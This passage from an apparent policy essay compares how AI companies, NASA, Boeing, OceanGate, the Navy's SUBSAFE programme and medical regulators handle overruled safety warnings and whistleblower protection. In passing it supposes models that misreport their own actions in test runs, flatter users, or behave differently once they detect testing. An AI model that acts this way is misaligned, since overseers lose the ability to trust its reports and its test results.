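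Google's best-known dispute was over a research paper on the risks of large language models. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, refused to withdraw the paper or take her name off it unless managers met certain conditions. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving internal files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. As with the OpenAI researchers in 2026, she was already in conflict with management, and the official reason was a breach of information rules.

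Frances Haugen left Facebook, now Meta, in 2021 and gave thousands of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the press. Her complaints were about social media rather than AI models, but her case shows the advantage of documents over an anonymous interview, since readers could check what Facebook's own researchers had written.

Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures shortly before the company's Grok chatbot caused an outcry over sexualised images of real people, CNN reported in January 2026. They didn't publicly blame a dispute over safety and could have left for other reasons, but their departures left fewer people in a position to object.

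### The companies' own reporting channels

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It bans retaliation and gives staff an anonymous hotline. A researcher who thought a lawful release was unwise could probably use the hotline, but the policy would not require anyone to delay the release while they considered the complaint.

Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. In July 2024, it admitted that some of its earlier severance agreements had contained such clauses, and it freed the people who had signed them from those clauses. The promise covers criticism of a lawful release, which most whistleblower laws do not. But employees must still keep confidential information secret, and the best evidence against a release is usually confidential.

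A non-retaliation rule is hard to enforce because a company will almost never admit that it dismissed someone for objecting. It will give another reason, which may be true. If the same executives investigate the employee and decide whether the dismissal was retaliation, the rule depends on their honesty. An employee who doubts their honesty needs a court or regulator that can see the evidence.

### What the law protects

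California's SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

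The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of the law, so a researcher who reasonably believes that a lawful release could help someone build a biological weapon can qualify, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The law probably doesn't cover objections to a model that flatters users. The experienced model designers who had misgivings about GPT-4o might also have been excluded because assessing catastrophic risks may not have been part of their job.

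Large developers must also tell their officers and directors, at least every quarter, what was reported through the anonymous channel and how the company responded. The company must leave out any officer or director whom a complaint accuses of wrongdoing. This partly fills a gap in OpenAI's framework, which doesn't require anyone to tell the board that leadership rejected safety advice. But a release can be planned, disputed and completed within a quarter, so the directors may not learn of a complaint until after the release.

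SB 53 helps employees most if a dispute reaches court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Doing so would require the kind of detail that OpenAI has withheld about the October dismissals. However, the law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, not to METR or Greenblatt, so it may not protect the conversations at the centre of the dispute.

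In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Staff can also report to the authorities, and can sometimes go public, for example when the danger is imminent. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of the law, so a researcher has some room to argue that the rules cover a release that technically complies. Disagreeing with management about how much risk is acceptable would not be enough.

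New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates developers of the most advanced models but has no whistleblower protection of its own. The state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It doesn't have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, so it could cover smaller dangers.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Existing federal law protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it would cover a report about a lawful release only if the company had misled investors about that release.

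| Protection | Who may receive the report | Does it cover a lawful release that a researcher thinks is unwise? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal policy | Managers and the company's hotline | Probably, but the company judges its own compliance |
| SB 53 | Managers, certain colleagues, the attorney general and federal authorities | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
| EU whistleblower rules | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Only if the release arguably defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
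| RAISE Act | No channel for employees | No |
| New York labour law | Supervisors and public bodies | Only if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Federal AI bill | Managers, federal regulators and Congress | Only if the danger is substantial and specific, and only once Congress passes it |

In the invented case of the model that misreports its actions in 2% of test runs, a safety researcher would have a strong claim under SB 53 if the model controlled systems where one false report could kill many people. If the model mostly helped office workers with spreadsheets, the researcher would have to rely on the company's promise not to retaliate.

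## What engineering accident inquiries found about overruled warnings

The public learns about disputes at AI companies mostly through leaks and company statements. After a serious engineering accident, investigators can often question everyone involved and read the internal documents, so their reports contain some of the most detailed evidence on how organisations overrule warnings.

### The night before Challenger's launch

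On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but rubber hardens in the cold. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from both sides of the argument the night before the launch.

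That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (-3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had blown past the main seal on that flight. Thiokol raised its concerns on a first call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that the company wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

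A second call began at 8:45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold would slow the main O-ring and that, by the time it failed, the backup might no longer seal either. Asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which suggested temperature wasn't the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more.

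Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, rejected the recommendation because he thought the backup O-ring would hold. He also objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have asked whether the company expected him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which effectively gave Thiokol a veto. At this point Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, backed his engineers.

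Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

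At about 11 pm, Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. NASA's managers told him the matter was not his concern and they would pass on his points as advice.

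| Official | Role | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | The engineers' case and the reversal, but not what happened in the private discussion |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had opposed launching below 53°F, and the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Nothing about the objection |
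| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA, above Aldrich | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich late that night, but only about other matters, such as the ships due to recover the boosters. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question belonged at his level and had been resolved there. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched that day if they had known all the facts.

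### From "show it is safe" to "show it is unsafe"

Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that the burden was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody announced the change, and he did not notice it at the time. Mulloy and Hardy may have thought they were only asking hard questions, as they did before every flight. But this time they were questioning a case for waiting, and when the evidence is weak, that favors a launch, whereas questioning a case for launching favors a delay.

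The engineers could not have met the new standard. Challenger's boosters had six joints of this kind, and five of them held. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof that the seals would fail would therefore have been wrong. The engineers could show only that the launch was outside the range of their experience. Under the expected-loss rule, this could easily have been enough to justify a delay, because losing a few hours or days is a small loss compared with seven lives.

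Mulloy had a reasonable point that a fixed limit of 53°F could stop NASA from launching through much of the winter, and that deserved more thought than one evening allowed. But NASA could have postponed this launch and argued about a permanent limit afterwards. On the first call, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. The participants compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Delaying the launch by a day would have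 given someone time to make this comparison.

Thiokol's veto failed because the managers who held it depended on NASA for business. The Commission concluded that they reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The engineers had no veto of their own and no way to reach Aldrich. Sending him a written copy of their objection with Kilminster's fax would have taken almost no effort and would have shown him that the silence on the call did not mean agreement. Boisjoly thought that managers had the right to decide after hearing him, so he saw no point in saying more. NASA has since created a formal way for staff to appeal such decisions.

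### Diane Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers made the important mistake together, over several years, and that the managers broke no rules. She rejected the simpler account in which managers knew the danger and overruled their engineers. Each time O-rings came back damaged, the staff studied the damage, found a safety margin and judged the risk acceptable. The accepted damage then became the baseline for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

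Much of the official evidence supports her. From December 1982, NASA classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After serious damage in 1985, it formally restricted further launches, and Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the restriction. Marshall no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly reporting system never brought it to their attention. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night came from an earlier presentation that had set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

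Vaughan's account also explains why the engineers' argument failed. Both NASA and the engineers expected numbers, so an observation that the seals were "away from goodness" sounded weak to everyone. The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the Commission's work and likewise blamed years of poor technical decisions more than bad communication.

Her explanation doesn't excuse the decision made on the last night. The engineers had recognised that this launch was different, and a rule that sent such disputes to Aldrich might have stopped it. But fixing only the last meeting would still have left a standard that weakened with each success. An AI company that asks whether a new model is "no worse than the last one" has the same problem. If each of five releases misreports its work 20% more often than the one before, each increase may look tolerable, but the fifth model misreports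 about two and a half times as often as the one the company started with. The company should also compare each model with the limit it originally set.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph it.

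The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced three separate requests for images of the shuttle. The head of the group that studied launch photographs made the first on the second day of the flight. A manager at a contractor and Rodney Rocha, an engineer on the team assessing the damage, each made one on the sixth day. Two NASA managers contacted the Defense Department, which began to help. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for someone with a formal "requirement" for the pictures but did not ask the team assessing the damage. She found no one and had the request cancelled. Rocha wrote but never sent an email saying that refusing the images was wrong.

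His team needed images to establish how bad the damage was, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for images. As with Challenger, the people who were worried had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

Ham also doubted that anyone could do much about a damaged wing in orbit. If that were true, images would have had little value. But a later NASA study, done at the board's request, concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had learned of the damage early enough. The rescue would have been difficult and might have failed, but getting the pictures would have taken little effort, and nobody could estimate the crew's chances without them. Investigators counted eight missed opportunities during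 the flight, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with power over the shuttle's technical standards. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". In the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, managers in Mulloy's position could not have waived the restriction on the O-rings or stopped calling their erosion an anomaly.

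NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. The board had found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funds and could not afford much analysis of their own. A manager who funds safety work can weaken it without overruling anyone, by refusing to pay for another test. Staff who rely on that manager for next year's budget may also ask for less. Jan Leike described a similar problem at OpenAI, where he said his safety team struggled to get computing power.

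### Dissent during the Starliner flight

NASA already had technical authorities in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the crew recovered four of them in time to dock. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the two astronauts should return in the capsule. NASA's inquiry, released in February 2026, describes the argument in unusual detail.

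People inside NASA, including the technical authorities, felt that the programme's leaders undervalued or ignored their views, according to the extract in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026). They believed the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One person recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures* reports that others outside the programme felt excluded from discussions.

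The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The engineers had met the same reversal in 1986 and 2003. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. The investigators, who drew on 66 interviews for their organisational findings, also heard about yelling.

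The objectors eventually succeeded. NASA's governance procedures forced further analysis, and the agency brought Starliner home without its crew. The astronauts waited for another spacecraft and spent about nine months in orbit instead of the planned eight days or so. An independent authority can therefore change a decision even when the people running the programme resent its involvement. But a less determined group might have given up. In February 2026, NASA's safety panel still counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

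NASA could have fixed part of the problem simply by declaring a formal mishap after the docking. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said this would have made it much clearer who had to decide and how. Constant deadlines made things worse. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch. Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that such urgency gives more real authority to whoever makes the proposal.

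### Boeing's employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led new software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on its behalf.

Regulators have long used manufacturers' engineers in this way because these engineers know the aircraft and the FAA has too few engineers of its own. At Boeing, the FAA originally appointed these representatives, who reported directly to the agency. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them through its own unit, under the FAA's supervision. They still had a duty to the public, but Boeing paid them and its managers influenced their careers.

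The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees authorized to act for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these employees had known about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the flight-control software and called the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

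The survey covered representatives in general, and "potential" pressure may include some mild cases. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the approval of the 737 MAX. But in August 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing for pressure on representatives at its South Carolina plant and for a management structure that exposed them to it. Congress then tightened the rules, and Boeing reorganised the unit.

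In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the new law reported a gap between Boeing's managers and staff, and a fear of retaliation (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*). The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities to interfere with the representatives, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. So someone with the legal power to refuse approval can still have good reason not to use it. Safety staff at AI companies are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, since most have no legal duty to a regulator and no regulator to report to.

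### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018, its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, wrote an inspection report listing faults in the vessel. The chief executive, Stockton Rush, went through it with him in a two-hour meeting. Lochridge lost his job immediately afterwards, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others.

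The U.S. Coast Guard found that the deaths aboard the Titan submersible were preventable (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Investigators found that OceanGate used dismissals and "the looming threat of being fired" to discourage safety concerns, as quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company's leaders also put money, customers and operations ahead of the mission director's authority over each dive. Under such conditions, an official with formal authority to stop a dive can have no real chance to use it.

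Lochridge had inspected an earlier hull. OceanGate found damage in that hull in 2019 and built a new one, which later imploded. His report therefore can't have identified the fatal damage, but his wider objection applied to both hulls. He thought the company had not tested the carbon fibre properly and relied too much on sensors to warn of a failure. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) found that OceanGate never checked the finished cylinder against its design values or showed that the sensors would give enough warning.

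Rush, who piloted the final dive, had told Lochridge that he had "no desire to die" and regarded the dives as one of the safest things he would ever do. People often propose making managers more careful by having them bear the losses from their decisions, but Rush already had his own life at stake. Personal risk can restrain a manager who ignores harm to other people, but not one who has misjudged the probability of harm and dismisses those who disagree.

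Lochridge also complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him, he countersued, and they settled in November 2018. The agency closed its case the following month. Good Morning America reported that he told the Coast Guard hearing he had not wanted to put his family through any more. The settlement resolved the dispute about his job without addressing the hull. A process for protecting objectors therefore needs to pass the safety complaint to someone who can inspect the product, even if the objector gives up.

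### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best-known example of a safety authority with a good record. The Navy created it in December 1963, eight months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep seawater out or help it return to the surface. The Columbia investigators cited it as a model for NASA.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and the managers can choose only from the designs it accepts. A safety and quality office checks that the work complies and audits the shipyards and the other groups. None of the three can certify a submarine alone.

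A manager who can't meet a requirement has to ask the technical authority for a waiver and give reasons, and the Navy records every departure from the requirements. The technical authority doesn't benefit from an earlier delivery date, so it has less reason than Mulloy had to approve one waiver after another. The burden of proof is on those seeking certification. They must provide "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone else can verify, and the Navy treats work without it as uncertified even if a skilled person did it well.

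Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and one since then, the Scorpion in 1968. The Scorpion had not received SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine has sunk.

The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should because it includes the much cruder submarines of the First World War era. From 1946 to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, so the improvement is still large. Some of it probably came from better designs, materials and navigation, but nobody can say how much because the Navy had no comparison group of submarines outside the programme. The evidence requirement also depends on honesty. A metallurgist at a foundry that supplied the Navy's shipbuilders falsified strength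 tests on submarine steel for about three decades before anyone caught her.

SUBSAFE has also had advantages an AI company would lack. It covers a limited set of physical parts, and engineers largely understand how those parts fail. The Navy can keep a submarine in port without losing customers to a rival. An AI company could copy the separation of powers fairly directly, but its technical authority would have much weaker evidence for setting its requirements.

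### How far to trust inquiries

Inquiries usually begin after a disaster, and investigators who look for warnings in a large organisation will nearly always find some. They already know which warning was right, but the managers had to pick it out from many others. Mulloy had issued waivers for six earlier flights, all of which returned safely. If the seventh had too, there would have been no Commission to criticise the waivers.

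Suppose an organisation receives 100 serious warnings, of which ten are right, and managers overrule half of each kind. Five disasters follow, and all five inquiries find an overruled warning. The 45 false warnings that managers overruled lead to no disaster, so no inquiry examines them. Someone who read only the inquiries would think objectors are always right, although they are right one time in ten.

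The managers may still have been unwise to overrule them. If a disaster causes a loss of 100 and a delay a loss of 5, heeding the 50 overruled warnings would have caused losses of 250 from delays and prevented losses of 500. But if only two in 100 warnings were right, heeding them all would do more harm than good. Inquiries can't establish how often warnings are right because they rarely count the false alarms.

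The objectors' caution about Starliner was reasonable however the capsule's return went, since NASA had another safe way to bring the crew home. Starliner also shows how hard it is to judge a warning by the outcome, even when nobody dies. The capsule landed safely without its crew, which could suggest that the objectors kept two people in orbit for months unnecessarily. But another thruster failed on the way down and left no backup for one direction of control. If the remaining thruster had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

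Witnesses also have reputations to protect. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem through the flight reviews, but the Commission found that the reviews for Challenger did not mention it. Mulloy and Hardy recalled McDonald making a point during the call that seemed to support launching, which seems inconsistent with McDonald's account of arguing for delay. Inquiries are most reliable where documents, or witnesses with opposing interests, agree. In the Challenger case, they agree that the engineers first recommended against launching and that Aldrich never heard about that recommendation.

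*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* warns against blaming a failure "only on the last step in a complex process". Investigators can trace how information moved through an organisation and where it stopped. Similar failures in three NASA missions in less than four decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. But investigators have much more trouble showing that a different procedure would have saved lives without causing many needless delays.

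### How a rocket launch compares with a model release

In both engineering and AI, people have to decide by a date that others have planned around, using tests that don't quite cover the conditions ahead. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, much like the GPT-4o testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Google's senior leaders may have approved Bard without knowing that two reviewers opposed it, much as Moore approved Challenger's launch without knowing about the engineers' objections. These similarities concern how people pass on and weigh doubts, so the lessons about the burden of proof and written objections should carry over well.

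The physical risks are less alike. A shuttle launch can't be done in part, but a company can give a model to a small group of users and watch what happens. Unless the model is open-weight, the company can also withdraw it. This limits the damage from a mistake and weakens the case for a veto over small updates.

In other respects the AI decision is harder. NASA learned 73 seconds into Challenger's flight that launching had been a mistake, but a company may never learn that a model helped somebody plan an attack. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which was not a risk when testing O-rings in the cold. Thousands of people try to get round a model's safeguards, whereas nobody was trying to make the seals fail. The astronauts had chosen to fly, although nobody told them about the O-rings, but many of the people a model could harm have never used it.

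A launch also has an obvious last moment for objections, but an AI model can do damage before the company decides to release it, as in the Hugging Face incident. If safety staff can object only at the final release meeting, some of their warnings will come too late.

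## How medical device and drug makers sign off a product

The rules for medical devices and drugs specify in advance who must sign off a release and which checks must come first. Accident inquiries study releases that went wrong, but these rules also govern the thousands of releases that nobody investigates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both industries. Its new quality rules for devices took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopt ISO 13485, an international standard for how manufacturers manage design, production and complaints.

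### Who can stop a device

The American device rules do not give any one department a veto. ISO 13485 requires top management to give the people who check quality the independence and authority they need, but lets the company choose those people. Much of the power to stop a product comes from a written rule, reproduced in *8.2.6 Monitoring and measurement of product*, that a company may not release a product until it has satisfactorily completed the planned checks. The company must also record who authorised the release. ISO 9001, the general quality standard for other industries, has a similar rule but, unlike the device standard, lets a "relevant authority" approve an exception.

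A quality manager can therefore point to an unfinished test, and the standard gives the chief executive no authority to skip it. A product that has failed a check can still be released under a "concession" if someone justifies it, the product meets its legal requirements and the record names whoever approved it. This exception is sensible, but recording the approver's name offers limited protection, as Mulloy's six formal waivers of the restriction on Challenger's O-rings show.

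If a manufacturer breaks the rules, the device is legally considered adulterated and "any person responsible" is open to regulatory action, according to the *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. A manager with the authority to prevent such a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having intended it.

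### One device from plan to release

The FDA training module *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* follows an invented device that first responders need to carry. The company begins with a plan that lists who may make which decisions. It then turns the need for a "portable" device into design inputs, the requirements that the device has to meet. The team first writes a weight of three pounds plus or minus one kilogram, which mixes units. They correct this to three pounds plus or minus one pound, and someone approves the requirement.

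When FDA issued its new rules in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), it explained that where ISO 13485 requires approval of a document, the document must be signed and dated. The agency had first proposed wording that seemed to require signatures on all records, but dropped it after manufacturers objected.

Next, a team from sales, research, quality and regulatory affairs reviews the design. The team realises that responders will carry the device along with other equipment, so the device must now also fit a standard emergency bag. Weighing the device more carefully would not have revealed this need. OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update had a similar gap, because none of them measured flattery.

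Verification checks the device against the written requirements, so the team weighs it on a calibrated scale and packs it into a coast guard emergency bag. Validation checks whether it works for the people who will use it, so coast guard personnel try production units in a clinical study. The plans for both must state the methods, the statistical techniques and the results that count as a pass. The company must finish validation before it releases the device to customers, and must show that the factory can make it consistently.

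| Step | Who signs, or whom the record names | What this attests |
|---|---|---|
| Design inputs | The person who approves them signs | The requirements are complete, clear and consistent |
| Design outputs, such as specifications and manufacturing instructions | The person who approves them signs | They meet the requirements and are ready to use |
| Design review | The record names those who took part | They examined the results and listed what still needed doing |
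| Verification and validation | Someone approves the test plan, and staff record the results | The device meets its requirements and suits its intended use |
| Release | The record names the person who authorised it | The planned checks are complete and the product passed |
| Later design changes | Someone approves each change before it takes effect | The company has reviewed the change and tested it where necessary |

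Each of these people signs a narrow claim that another person can check, not a statement that the device is safe. An engineer can honestly sign that a device weighs between two and four pounds, and it will be clear later if that was false. But everyone can sign truthfully even when the device has a danger that none of their statements covers.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

A separate standard, ISO 14971, describes how a manufacturer decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. At a town hall transcribed in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), officials explained that FDA doesn't require companies to follow the standard and accepts other suitable methods. They defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as the expected-loss rule does, but said companies don't have to put a number on it.

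Under ISO 14971, top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the plan for each device sets criteria based on that policy. Staff list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce it by changing the design, adding protective features or, as a last resort, warning users. They then compare the remaining risk with the criteria. If a risk is still too high and they can't practicably reduce it further, the company can go ahead only if the medical benefits outweigh it. The company also judges all the remaining risks together. Before the device goes on sale, people authorized under the plan review the work.

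The standard leaves it to the device company to choose an acceptable level of risk. This partly resembles OpenAI's arrangement, where leadership can accept "any residual risks", but a device company has to write its criteria before it knows the results.

### The independent reviewer

The older American rules required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). ISO 13485 requires only representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. When commenters pointed out the omission, FDA agreed that the explicit requirement was gone and said companies needed the flexibility to balance independent review against their available staff. In January 2026, an official added that FDA still expected reviewers who could provide "meaningful oversight".

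An inspector can still question a review in which the designers approved their own work, but would find it harder to call the lack of an independent reviewer a violation. In explaining the change, FDA cited no evidence on how many faults these reviewers had caught. The agency wanted to bring its rules into line with other countries' and estimated that the full set of changes would save about $532 million a year.

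Losing the old rule may matter little, since it gave the outside reviewer no veto and a company could satisfy it with an engineer from another project who reported to the same boss. But it did guarantee that one reviewer had not helped create the design under review, which seems worth keeping at a company that can spare the person. ISO 13485 still forbids auditors from auditing their own work, but audits usually look at how a company follows its procedures and may come too late to change a design.

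The new rules also let FDA inspectors read a company's internal audits and management reviews, which were previously exempt, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. Some commenters had warned that this might make the reports less complete or useful. FDA replied that other regulators could already see them and that companies kept these records anyway. That reply answers the objection about extra work better than the one about candour. AI companies would face the same problem with recorded dissent. If a regulator might read a safety researcher's objection, the researcher may write it more cautiously, but a manager may also answer it more carefully.

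### The drug maker's quality unit

An American drug maker must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* also makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures that affect a drug's quality, so production managers can't get a bad batch through by loosening the limit without its approval. The unit must also have adequate laboratory facilities available to it, a guarantee that NASA's safety staff lacked before the Columbia accident.

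Other parts of the drug rules require the unit to review a batch's records before release. They also require the company to reject any batch that fails its specifications, although the company can sometimes reprocess the material. The unit can therefore refuse a batch that passed its tests, for example because the records look unreliable, but it can't approve one that failed. This combines a veto with a rule written beforehand. An executive gains less by appointing a lenient head of quality than they would if the unit had only a veto, because even a lenient head can't waive the specifications.

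The unit still depends on the company. The regulation doesn't specify whom the unit's head must report to, and it doesn't protect anyone's pay or promotion. A firm can also disregard the unit's legal authority, as happened in one inspection finding published by FDAnews. The firm's written procedure left out the unit's power to approve and reject batches, and someone outside the unit both approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released it.

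It's hard to tell how often this happens. In FDA's yearly counts of inspection findings, one of the most common problems at drug makers is that the unit's responsibilities are not in writing or that staff don't fully follow them. That category includes sloppy paperwork as well as units that managers ignore. The counts also leave out cases where a quality manager considered rejecting a batch but decided it wasn't worth the argument.

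### Two European officeholders

In the European Union, a named individual must sign off each batch of a drug before it goes on sale. The EU's 2001 directive on medicines requires each manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, normally someone with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and practical experience of testing drugs. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked each batch according to the law and the drug's official authorisation. Countries can suspend a Qualified Person who is under investigation for neglecting these duties.

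The manufacturer pays the Qualified Person, so the conflict of interest at Boeing could arise here too. But if the manufacturer replaces this person unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately. It could still dismiss someone for refusing to certify a batch, but the regulator could then ask what had happened. An AI company could accept a similar duty for its head of safety. This would partly answer the selection objection, because the company would find it harder to replace a strict head of safety unnoticed.

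A personal certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In 2018, regulators found that some batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, contained a probable carcinogen called NDMA. A change in the manufacturing process several years earlier had created the impurity. The routine tests didn't look for it, so a conscientious Qualified Person could have certified every one of those batches.

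The EU requires medical device makers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. Since May 2021, this person has had to ensure that the company properly checks devices before release, keeps its technical documents up to date, follows up on devices in use and reports serious incidents. This person must not suffer any disadvantage within the company for doing the job properly, whether they are an employee or an outside contractor.

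The compliance person doesn't personally certify each batch, and the regulation gives them no explicit veto. They have better protection than the head of an American quality unit but less power to stop a product. That protection may be as hard to enforce as AI companies' non-retaliation rules.

### Philips' breathing machines

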